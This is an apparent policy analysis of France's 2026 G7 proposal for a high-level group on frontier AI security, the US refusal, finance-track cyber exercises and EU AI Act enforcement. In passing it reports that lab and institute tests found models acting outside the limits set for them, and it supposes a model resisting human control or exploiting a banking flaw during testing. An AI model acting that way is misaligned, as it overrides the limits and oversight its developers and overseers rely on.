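Le Hénanff hosted the second ministerial meeting online on 20 October 2026. The ministers discussed AI security and the protection of young people online, and France issued a chair's statement on AI security. A short passage in the statement is the fullest public description of the high-level group. Japan's communications ministry published the results of the meeting the next day. 春夏冬 reported on the statement using the ministry's provisional Japanese translation, so English versions of its wording are approximate.

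### Risks, measures and incidents

France began by reporting that the ministers had stressed AI's "transformative opportunities" in productivity, public services, science and medicine. It then described two kinds of risk from frontier models. The models themselves can have cybersecurity problems or behave in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control, and people can misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

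The misuse list matches the one in the Paris declaration and still omits nuclear weapons. The mention of loss of control is new, as the ministers had written only of "design flaws" in May. By October the subject was harder to leave out, because UK AISI, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which models acted outside the limits set for them.

The title still refers to the "security" of frontier models. Its Japanese version uses セキュリティ, borrowed from the English "security", whereas the Japanese translation of the G7's May declaration uses 安全性, which usually means safety, for the aim of secure AI. France may have chosen "security" to keep the Americans, who avoided "safety", involved.

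The United States attended, so France is very unlikely to have reported a discussion that the American delegation would deny having. But the statement attributes one claim only to the French presidency, which "recognised" that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and effects, so that their opportunities and risks are "essentially global". A government that accepts this will find it harder to argue that it can deal with the risks by itself. That may be why the sentence doesn't mention the other ministers, although the omission could also be a drafting accident.

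According to the statement, the discussion showed that several approaches within the G7 were converging. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before and during its release. A developer might, for example, let an outside institute test the model without its safeguards before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. France did not call for any of these measures to become compulsory.

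The members' approaches had at least converged on testing models before release. Britain and the United States both did this for some models. In early September the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Axios (2026) that the EU was also working on a framework for pre-deployment testing and access for trusted partners. She said the EU was discussing the subject with its G7 partners. The members still differed on whether a developer could refuse a test and on who would see the results.

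The passage on incidents went furthest beyond the ministers' May declaration, which had not mentioned them. France wrote that the members needed a "coordinated and convergent approach" to understanding and identifying the risks and incidents of frontier models, and to sharing information about them. Convergence matters because governments can't compare incidents until they agree on what counts as one. If Britain reports every attempted break-in during a test and Japan reports only attacks that cause losses, Britain's models will seem far more dangerous. The statement, as reported, contains no common definition, deadline or form for such reports.

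France also said the G7 had a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models. This was its general position that year. In a press kit for the May meeting, the Direction générale des Entreprises, a department of the economy ministry, had called multilateralism a reliable way to define common reference points.

The statement recommends using the work of national bodies and international organisations, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It does not propose that the G7 build a testing institution. Its examples are the International Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework and several standards organisations. Of these last, ISO and IEC write international technical standards, and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC write European ones. Standards organisations could turn one institute's test into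 a procedure that others can follow, but they could not make a company submit a model for testing.

### Japan's position

Japan had an interest in this reliance on existing work because it had started the Hiroshima process. Hisayuki Fujii, its communications minister, told the meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models. He described the Hiroshima process as a common foundation for AI governance and wanted it to respond quickly to new risks and technical progress.

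Fujii offered three contributions. Japan would work with the other G7 countries and the OECD on safety, including risk assessment and information sharing. It would spread the G7's values through the Hiroshima Friends Group, a voluntary association that listed 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026. It would also develop trustworthy AI with like-minded countries and the Global South.

The first offer overlaps with what France wanted the high-level group to do. But the ministry's account of Fujii's remarks, as 春夏冬 reports it, includes no endorsement of the group. Japan could have provided everything Fujii mentioned through existing bodies.

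春夏冬 thinks the statement served Japan well because Japan could bring its own framework into a system built from existing parts, whereas a new international institution would have started a contest over its design and leadership. He is less satisfied with Japan's contribution to that framework. Only seven of the organisations that had answered the new questionnaire by early October were Japanese, the same number as in the first published set.

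On 5 November, the day after Le Hénanff spoke in the Senate, officials from the Japanese communications ministry and the French economy ministry met in Tokyo for their first talks on digital policy in almost two years. According to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026), the Japanese explained the progress of the Hiroshima process, and the French presented the results of the G7 ministers' meetings and their own work on trustworthy AI. The agenda item called "AI" in 2024 was now called "AI security". The two sides announced no new agreement or joint project.

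### The four existing channels

In a footnote to the statement, France listed four G7 groups that already dealt with parts of the problem. The groups belong to different "tracks", the G7's term for the separate series of meetings that digital, finance and foreign ministries hold.

The Digital and Technology Working Group, whose membership the footnote does not give, is the closest to Le Hénanff's ministerial meetings. This track had produced the Hiroshima texts and the Paris declaration. Its officials are used to thinking about AI models, but they mostly write principles and compare policies, and they don't defend networks.

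National cybersecurity agencies make up the Cybersecurity Working Group. ANSSI, the French agency, hosted the group's plenary meeting in Paris on 27 May. According to ANSSI's *G7* (2026), the meeting's four priorities were AI, telecommunications, small firms and the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

Its main work on AI so far is a document, published in mid-May, on the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a system's components. Germany and Italy negotiated the document, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) commended it in its declaration from that meeting. If someone finds a fault in a component, a hospital can check the list for its AI product to see whether the product is affected. But a list of components won't reveal that a model has become good at hacking.

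The Cyber Expert Group consists of cybersecurity specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. In a statement published by the British finance ministry, HM Treasury (2025), it encouraged governments to follow developments in AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cybersecurity risks early. On 19 May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had appeared, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 finance ministers had agreed to strengthen their exchange of information in light of such models, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

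The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, named after the site of Japan's 2016 summit, belongs to the foreign ministries' track and deals with how states behave in cyberspace. Its diplomats would discuss any joint response if, for example, a foreign intelligence service used an AI model to attack a power grid.

None of these groups covers all the risks in the statement. Three of the four deal with cybersecurity, and none of the channels, as described, is an obvious place to send a warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The digital group could receive it, but would probably then have to find the right health and security officials in each country.

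### The finance ministers' exercises

The finance track went ahead with practical work on frontier AI in the same month. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and Katayama announced the next day that they would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. The exercises are to test how well the financial system would cope with AI-driven cyberattacks. Katayama said they had made the decision at the Bangkok meeting, according to Reuters, cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026).

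In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis. An organiser might tell them that payments have stopped at two large banks and then, an hour later, that the same fault has appeared in another country. The officials have to say whom they would call, what they would tell the public and who could order a bank to disconnect. They don't attack any real system or run a frontier model. The exercise can expose simple weaknesses, such as two authorities that each expect the other to warn the banks.

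The finance officials' Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across the G7 countries on 18 May, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). This appears to be the cross-border coordination exercise that the Bank of Japan announced in *G7サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる2026年クロスボーダー協調演習実施の公表* (2026). The planned exercises add the question of what AI changes. EconoTimes warns that AI can shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and that one incident can spread because many banks rely on the same infrastructure and suppliers. Sellers notes in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026) that the planned scenarios resemble the catastrophes insurers have modelled for years.

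The official text was worded more cautiously than Katayama's remarks. In its communiqué from Bangkok, the French presidency wrote that the ministers had "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risks in finance and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* observed that this only partly confirmed an earlier Financial Times report about the exercises. The finance track had completed a simulation in May and publicly announced a plan for the AI exercises, but had not yet held them. By 17 October officials had not given a date for the AI exercises.

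The finance officials' work was still further along than Le Hénanff's group, for fairly practical reasons. They already had a group with the right members. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that the G7 leaders had also given them a written task at Évian. Above all, they could prepare for an attack without seeing an unreleased American model or asking the US government what its testers had found. Their success shows that the G7 could still agree on work to limit the damage from frontier AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the members would have agreed to examine the models together.

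### Two descriptions of the high-level group

France reported that the members "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen coordination, based on existing G7 channels. One was "the option of establishing a dedicated high-level group" to help the relevant G7 tracks coordinate, including when serious, fast-moving developments in frontier models cut across several fields.

The group is one of several possibilities, and the members have only considered it. Its stated purpose is to connect the four channels. The reference to fast-moving developments suggests that France had in mind an emergency in which officials from different ministries would need to reach a common view within hours or days.

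Two weeks later, Le Hénanff described a more ambitious group to the Senate. According to Κουνέλη's account of the hearing, the group itself would assess the safety of the models and exchange information about risks and incidents. In the chair's statement, its role was to coordinate government work on the models.

There are at least two possible explanations for the difference. Le Hénanff may have told senators what France originally wanted, while the statement recorded the weaker version that remained after the talks. Or the difference may come partly from summarizing. The statement also covers risk assessment and information sharing, but in separate passages, and a minister describing the plan in a few words could easily attribute all of it to the group. Κουνέλη was relaying Politico's report of a speech in French, so the exact verb is weak evidence of what Le Hénanff said.

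The two versions would require very different resources. A coordinating committee needs a senior official from each government, a secure way to talk and a list of people to call. Its members could keep their existing jobs. A testing body, like the board Canada proposed, would need its own specialists, secure computers and agreements with developers.

A group could also assess models without testing them, by reading the results from UK AISI, CAISI and the other institutes and forming a joint opinion on how serious a danger was. This would fit both Le Hénanff's description and the statement's reliance on existing bodies, and is probably the most plausible version of the French plan. It would cost far less than a laboratory. But the group's judgment would be limited by the results that governments chose to give it, and most of the best results concern American models.

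### An illustration: a break-in through banking software

An invented example shows what the group might have added, and the danger it involves is plausible. According to The National (2026), cybersecurity experts think Anthropic's Mythos could greatly strengthen attacks on banks' systems.

Suppose UK AISI tests an American model that its developer plans to release in ten days. The model finds an unknown flaw in a payments program used by banks in all seven G7 countries, and exploits the flaw to take over a copy of a bank's server.

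UK AISI tells the developer and its own ministry, and a British official warns the digital working group. The digital ministries understand what the result means for AI policy. A model that found this flaw may well find others, and competing models may be able to do the same within months. But these officials can't repair the program and don't know which banks use it.

The British cybersecurity agency meanwhile contacts its counterparts in the Cybersecurity Working Group. They want the program's maker to fix the flaw, and they want the flaw kept secret until the fix is ready, because news of it would help attackers look for it. It may seem to them like any other serious flaw, unless someone tells them that a model found it and that the model will soon be on sale.

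The Bank of England warns the Cyber Expert Group. Financial supervisors can find out which banks are exposed and tell them to watch for strange payments or, in the worst case, to disconnect. The foreign ministries' group has little to do at first, but becomes useful if a hostile state seems to be using the flaw or if several governments want to raise the matter with Washington.

Each group has acted sensibly, but their actions can still conflict. If a supervisor in one country orders banks to disconnect on Tuesday, attackers may guess where the flaw is before the repair arrives on Friday. If everyone respects the cybersecurity agencies' wish for silence, the banks stay exposed without knowing it. Nobody in the four groups clearly has the job of asking the developer to postpone the release. A well-organised government would avoid some of this by bringing its own agencies together, but it can't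 do so for the other six G7 countries.

If the coordinating group described in the chair's statement existed, Britain would call one senior official in each capital on Monday. The officials could agree that the maker repairs the program first, that supervisors then warn the banks, and that nobody speaks publicly before Friday. Each official would relay the decision at home. The group would not need access to the model, because UK AISI has already tested it. The main drawbacks are that assembling the officials takes time and that more people would know the secret. If the problem is simple, the group could be slower than a direct call between two central banks.

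The group that Le Hénanff described would have to do more. Its members would want to know whether the model can break into other banking programs, whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to do so, and whether the British result is sound. They could answer some of these questions from UK AISI's records. French or Japanese experts would need access to the model to check the rest, and the developer could refuse. Even if it agreed, they would have less than ten days to run their checks.

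Both versions depend on the government that finds the problem first. If CAISI had discovered the flaw, the United States might have repaired its own systems before telling anyone, consistent with its reasons for wanting to test new models before the British. A high-level group would give American officials a place to share such a warning, but it would not help the other six governments learn of one that Washington withheld.

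### What France left undefined

France did not settle who would sit in the group. "High-level" could mean ministers' deputies, heads of cybersecurity agencies or national security advisers, and each would run it differently. If every track sent its own people, the group would have about 30 members, too many for a crisis call. If each government sent one person, that person would need authority over several ministries. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle arrangements among its ministries beforehand to take part properly from the start. The statement, as reported, also does not specify whether the OECD or the testing institutes would have a seat.

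France left the group's mandate just as open. The group might only have passed on information, or it might have issued joint warnings, recommended that a developer delay a release, or asked an institute for a test. France did not set a threshold for a "serious" development or say who could call a meeting. Without a threshold, one government might have called a meeting for every new jailbreak, while another might have waited until a bank had lost money.

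The largest gap in the more ambitious version was access to models. The statement relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, so the group would have had no more power to obtain access than most of the national institutes. It might also have had less to offer a company, because a committee of officials would not find a model's faults and would mainly increase the number of people who knew about them.

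Keeping warnings secret would have been difficult even among allies. A useful warning about a model may contain a working method of attack, a company's trade secrets and intelligence about the people trying to use it. Governments protect these under different rules. The members would have had to decide who could read a warning, whether they could pass it to banks and hospitals, and what would happen after a leak. They could perhaps have started with summaries that describe the danger without the method, but France published no rules for sharing warnings.

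Finally, France's plan did not provide for money or staff. Officials could serve on a committee on their existing salaries, but even a small committee needs someone to keep the contact list current and the records safe. That work would probably have fallen to whichever country held the G7 presidency, which in 2027 would be the United States.

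## 4 November 2026: the refusal and the arguments on each side

The French Senate's economic affairs committee questioned Anne Le Hénanff on 4 November about AI policy in general. According to *Sécurité, emploi* (2026), a summary by the parliamentary television channel Public Sénat, she defended a French "third way" that would avoid dependence on Chinese and American models, and wanted public purchasing to support French technology companies. She also answered questions about cyberattacks and the environmental footprint of data centres. The summary does not mention the G7, so the failed talks were probably a small part of the hearing.

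Le Hénanff told the senators that her two meetings with G7 ministers had not succeeded because the United States had chosen its own approach. Κουνέλη, citing Politico, reports her as saying that the Americans were unwilling for now to issue a statement with the other six governments and had asked them to wait for the results of an American evaluation. She said France regretted this but would continue to work on the subject with other Europeans.

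A White House official told Politico that France had proposed a body without clearly defined responsibilities and that the administration was worried about needless bureaucracy. The official also pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, which was bringing government and industry together to speed up innovation and make AI models safe to use.

This account comes from a minister's public testimony and an unnamed official's comments. Le Hénanff was speaking to senators who could question her, and she had little reason to invent a diplomatic failure, though she did have an interest in blaming Washington for it. Nobody outside Politico can judge how senior the official was. But the refusal is fairly certain, because the official defended the American decision and, as far as the reports show, did not deny it. The request to wait for American results is less certain, because only Le Hénanff has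 mentioned it.

The United States withheld its consent to a joint declaration, which headlines described as "blocking" the plan. There was no vote or formal veto. Washington could not stop the other six members from cooperating among themselves, and it could drop its objection later.

### An unclear mandate

The official was right that the chair's statement left the group's responsibilities open, and a vague mandate can cause trouble for the country where most of the companies are based. The group could begin by exchanging warnings and, a year later, recommend that an American company delay a release. The company could ignore the recommendation, but it would then face awkward questions from customers and regulators in six other countries. Asia Society notes that some people already see a voluntary American review of new models as the start of a licensing system. They would presumably object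 more strongly to a review involving six foreign governments.

But governments usually settle a mandate by negotiating it, and France had presented the group only as an option. If vagueness was the main problem, Washington could have offered a narrower text, such as one limiting the group to passing on warnings. It may have done so in private, but neither Le Hénanff nor the official is reported to have mentioned a counterproposal. The talks may have made the text vaguer, since a presidency that wants a reluctant member's support has good reason to leave out whatever that member might dislike.

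Responsibility for frontier models within the US government is not very clear either. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington, where CAISI has the expertise and the security agencies have more authority but mostly lack specialised knowledge of model testing. The Super Intelligence Force's remit was only a few sentences long.

A G7 group needs a clearer mandate at the start than a president's own task force does, because the president can quickly rewrite his task force's remit, while changing the G7 group's would take the agreement of seven governments. This difference weakens the charge that the American objection was hypocritical. The need for a clear mandate was a good reason to ask France for a better draft, but a much weaker reason to reject the idea.

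### Needless bureaucracy

Whether the group was unnecessary depends on how much of its planned work other bodies were already doing. The table compares those bodies with the group as France described it in October.

| Body | Tests frontier models | Sets standards or methods | Collects incidents | Shares findings between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, by agreement with companies | Yes, with NIST | No general system | Case by case, as with Britain on Kimi K3 |
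| NSA, Treasury and CISA, under the June 2026 order | Planned, for hacking skill | Secret tests to identify frontier models | Planned clearinghouse for software flaws | No published commitment |
| UK AISI | Yes, by agreement with companies | Publishes methods | No general system | Case by case |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with legal powers | Yes, for the EU | Yes, from developers of the riskiest models | Mainly within the EU |
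| International Network | Joint exercises | Shared testing methods | No | Mainly methods and exercise results |
| OECD | No | Runs the Hiroshima reporting framework | Public database based on news reports | Publishes what it collects |
| The four existing G7 groups | No | Some guidance | No common system for AI | Mostly on cybersecurity |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | No, reviews existing evidence | Publishes reports |
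| Super Intelligence Force | No assigned role | No assigned role | No assigned role | No assigned role |
| France's high-level group | No | No | Could have exchanged reports | Yes, among all seven and on every type of risk |

The official has a good case on testing and standards. Several bodies already do this work and compete for a small number of specialists. A G7 laboratory would have needed the same people and the same access to models, and probably would have learned little that UK AISI or CAISI could not find out.

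Incident reporting has more gaps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but no other body in the table has a comparable power. The OECD's database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that companies keep quiet. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the June order in the United States told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. That should help when a model discovers a weakness in a power company's software, but it is of little use when a model gives someone laboratory instructions for a virus.

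The largest gap is in sharing findings between governments. Britain and the United States can exchange them directly, and cybersecurity officials have their own G7 group. But a G7 government that finds a model resisting human control, or helping with a biological weapon, has no standing channel for warning all six others, which France's group would have provided.

In a simple emergency, the group would have saved only a little work, because a government with urgent news can phone the other six. Agreeing on secrecy rules beforehand is harder. Without common rules, each of the 21 pairs of governments would need its own arrangement, so the group might have reduced the paperwork.

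Washington could reasonably have asked why France did not first try to expand an existing body. The International Network has the right experts, but its members include governments outside the G7 with which Washington may not want to share secrets, and its testers have no authority over bank supervisors. The G7's digital working group might have been a better choice. If each government had named one senior contact there, France could have achieved most of its plan without announcing a new group.

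### The Super Intelligence Force as an alternative

The official cited the Super Intelligence Force, which implied that the United States already had a better answer to the problem. But Trump had given the Force no task involving other governments, so France could not learn the results of American tests through it.

A more persuasive argument behind the comparison is that good cooperation inside the United States also protects people elsewhere. If the US government and an American company find and fix a fault before release, users in France and Japan get the corrected model too, and officials can spend their time on the fault instead of briefing six allies about it.

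This works when a company can fix the problem. But a test may show that a model is very good at breaking into networks. The developer can add safeguards, but attackers may get past them, and French banks would then need to know what kinds of attack to expect. The Force also cannot persuade American companies to fix a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI and UK AISI dealt with Kimi K3 by testing it together and publishing the results, which is closer to France's plan.

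But the Force could have been useful to France's group. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the State Department. A foreign government with an urgent warning might not know which to call. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, could have served as the group's American member and passed the warning on.

### Waiting for the American evaluation

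Le Hénanff's remark about an American evaluation is the hardest reason to interpret. She may have meant tests of particular models, or a review in which the administration would work out its own policy before negotiating with anyone else.

A policy review would make the request fairly reasonable. The White House had issued an order on frontier models in June, signed an accord with companies in September and announced the Force in October. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported in early September that the administration was divided over AI at home while it wanted other countries to follow its lead. A government that hasn't decided which office is in charge will struggle to promise the other six G7 governments a contact. It should still be able to estimate when the review will finish, but Le Hénanff's reported remarks include no date.

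If the Americans meant tests of models, the request is harder to defend. Companies release new frontier models so often that the testing never ends. The allies might also never see the results. The tests that determine which models fall under the June order are secret because, as Asia Society explains, they could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations.

It is also unclear how much testing the order will produce. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order states no purpose for the government's early access to a model beyond deciding whether it counts as a frontier model. They add that NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role, and that nobody has explained whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's own evaluations. An ally that agreed to wait for test results would want to know which agency would produce them.

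The members could have set up a channel for sharing results, with agreed contacts and secrecy rules, while the Americans carried on testing. Testing first does make sense for an individual warning, because a government that shared a half-finished result could alarm six others over a mistake. But Washington could have held back each finding until it was confident in it.

### Motives that Washington did not state

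Analysts and foreign politicians have suggested other motives for American policy on AI, mostly before the November refusal. The White House has cited none of them as a reason for rejecting France's group, so they remain inferences from the administration's actions elsewhere.

One obvious possible motive for the refusal is control over access to American models. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic and the White House's September request about British testing are both consistent with it. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the June episode as a demonstration that Washington could decide who had access and withdraw it instantly. Some French politicians had suspected such a motive for longer. After the 2025 Paris summit, a speaker in the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale said the United States had refused to sign the declaration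 because it wanted to keep its lead at all costs. But Britain, which had no such lead to protect, also refused to sign.

This motive would explain opposition to a group that assessed models itself, because its members would eventually have asked for access. But the group described in the chair's statement could have worked from results that governments already had, so the motive does not explain opposition to it. Washington may have expected the smaller group to grow into the larger one, which would also fit its complaint about the mandate.

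Secrecy may have mattered too. Asia Society notes that the National Security Agency has both an offensive and a defensive mission in cyberspace, so it may want to either repair or use a flaw that a model discovers. Other G7 governments also have secrets to protect, but a G7 group would not have forced anyone to reveal them. At Évian, Trump had already accepted that financial cyber experts should share information about frontier models "as appropriate", and France's group could have used the same condition.

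The clearest sign of a general US dislike of new international bodies came before Le Hénanff's first meeting. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the United States, which was preparing to host the G20 leaders in Miami in December, would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. If that was already US policy, France probably had little chance of agreement however carefully it defined the group's mandate. But the group would not have overseen any company, so an administration that objected only to oversight could still have accepted it.

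The Trump administration does join international groups on AI and sometimes creates them. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners, including Germany and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Washington leads these projects, which help American companies obtain materials and sell their technology.

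Washington probably objected more to the group's subject than to who led it, although that pattern makes American leadership look like the deciding factor. The United States was about to take over the G7 presidency, so it would have been chairing France's group within weeks. Sharing incidents and test results could produce bad news about American products, which Pax Silica is unlikely to do.

Washington may also prefer to deal with governments one at a time. It can then give Britain early access to a model without having to explain why Italy can't have the same. In a group of seven, the other five members would soon ask for whatever it conceded to one. Britain got its testing access back in October through private lobbying, and the "trusted partners" plan discussed at Évian would also have let Washington choose whom to favour.

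This approach leaves room for China, which is building its own international organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The US refusal makes it harder for Washington to argue that democracies can organise themselves better, although a G7 contact group would hardly have competed with the Chinese organisation for members.

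### The talks with China

In May 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and the Chinese government announced US-China talks on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society considers the talks one of the summit's most important results, but found that Washington had not issued a matching statement by July. The talks came out of trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Asia Society expected him to play an important part in the AI talks too.

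American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of the summer of 2026, this was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran them had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over those models.

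It expects the new talks to take at least one to two years and to start with limited steps, such as contacts between technical experts and measures against biological misuse. Preventing the spread of weapons knowledge may be the easiest subject, since neither government wants third parties to have it. Cybersecurity is more delicate because Washington suspects China of attacking American infrastructure and stealing technology. Asia Society thinks the two sides would discuss loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

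If the Trump administration was ready for such talks, it did not consider every discussion of AI risk with a foreign government needless bureaucracy. It was apparently willing to talk to its main rival through a channel whose mandate was also unsettled. This weakens the White House official's first objection, but only somewhat, because Washington had not publicly endorsed the talks as Beijing had.

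The talks are weaker evidence that Washington prefers bilateral deals on AI safety. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They evidently thought he still needed persuading. In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with Xi's.

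Talks with a rival also have a different purpose from France's plan. The United States and China can agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without sharing test results, whereas France wanted allies to tell one another what they had learned about particular models. A government could therefore consistently accept an understanding with China and refuse to share test results with France.

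China also has more to offer in such a deal because of its open-weight models and its computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries, including the other six G7 members. Washington may therefore be willing to talk to Beijing more because of China's importance in AI than because of any view about how many countries should take part.

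### Reactions

The other G7 governments seem to have said little in public about the American refusal. Some had good reasons to stay quiet. Britain had regained access to unreleased American models less than four weeks before the hearing, and a public complaint could have put that access at risk. Germany had just joined Pax Silica. Japan preferred to build on the Hiroshima process and had not publicly endorsed a new group in October.

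Macron continued to pursue the subject at a meeting in Paris. On 9 November, five days after the hearing, the Élysée published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which presents safe and widely available AI as a "shared interest and common responsibility". After the meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That supports France's general aim, but Britain could pursue standards there without defending France's proposed G7 group against US opposition.

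The big American developers also seem to have stayed out of the dispute. Amodei and Hassabis had wanted American leadership anyway. France's group could have provided a little of the international analysis that Altman had asked for at Évian, but it would have given the companies no formal role. The companies had just signed an accord with Trump, so they had little to gain from arguing with the White House over the group.

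Part of the French case already had support among researchers. Participants in a July discussion organised by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies generally agreed that independent evaluation should extend beyond the government institutes, and that evaluators needed more data on how AI behaves in real use. Shared incident reports would supply some of that data. However, the participants were not discussing a committee of senior officials, and universities or private testers could just as well do the wider evaluation.

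Londono of the Cato Institute, who welcomed the September accord as a step towards self-regulation, comes closest to the American position. But that praise was for the companies' own checks, which could exist alongside a G7 group. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted the G7's influence, telling Fortune (2026) in June that American and Chinese dominance left "not much space for other G7 economies to play a driving role". She was explaining why Washington would probably ignore G7 promises on inclusive AI, and did not argue that it would be right to do so.

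## What the other members can do, and the talks planned for December

At the Senate hearing, Le Hénanff proposed resuming the G7 talks in December and said France would meanwhile continue working "as Europeans", according to Κουνέλη. Her reported remarks included no date or new draft. By 6 December, France does not appear to have announced a date, format or agenda, and no other government seems to have publicly confirmed that it would attend.

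The silence doesn't prove that the talks had fallen through. Ministers can meet online at short notice, as they did in October, and there is almost no public record of the September meeting. 日本時事新聞 counts only two meetings of the G7's digital ministers in 2026, in Paris on 29 May and online on 20 October, so the September meeting was probably informal. France could hold another like it without telling the press.

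France hosted a G7 meeting on competition in AI in Paris on 4 December. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a gathering on AI inputs, such as chips, data and computing power. Competition officials look at whether a few companies control these inputs, not whether a model is dangerous.

France has not published a revised plan for the high-level group either. Defining the group's job more narrowly would answer the White House official's complaint about its mandate. But Washington had also asked the others to wait for its own evaluation, and a better draft would not change that request. If France wants a result before the end of the year, the digital ministers have an easier subject in the international platform France proposed in October for scientific cooperation on the risks young people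 face online. The members are due to discuss how to launch it.

### The change of presidency

The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027. Until then, France can call a meeting, write the agenda and publish another chair's statement. After that, France can still raise the subject, but American officials will decide whether the ministers discuss it and will write the first draft of any text. Washington therefore doesn't need to refuse the plan again and can wait for the French presidency to end.

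The United States also chaired the G20 in 2026, and its position there gives some idea of what to expect. At the G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September, American officials urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI regulation, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that the two sides often deal with the same safety concerns. She may be right about the shared concerns, but the French plan failed over an institution, and the two sides had not moved closer on that.

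The United States changed its mind about a similar proposal the last time it chaired the G7. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the first Trump administration held out against it because it worried that too much attention to regulation would hamper innovation. In May 2020, the United States joined the resulting body, the Global Partnership on AI. Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, told the Associated Press at the time that democracies needed shared principles to counter China, and that changes to the group's scope had helped. The partnership was an advisory body and never handled secret test results, so joining it required very little of Washington. Still, the episode suggests that the administration might accept something like the French group if it could redesign it first.

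### The EU AI Act

The EU already has legal powers over companies that sell frontier models in Europe, and it doesn't need American consent to use them. This is the most concrete meaning of Le Hénanff's "as Europeans", since those powers apply in France, Germany and Italy.

The AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Frontier models are well above that. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

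Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

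The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

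The Commission has enforcement powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical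 infrastructure, and within ten days for a death. Companies that didn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

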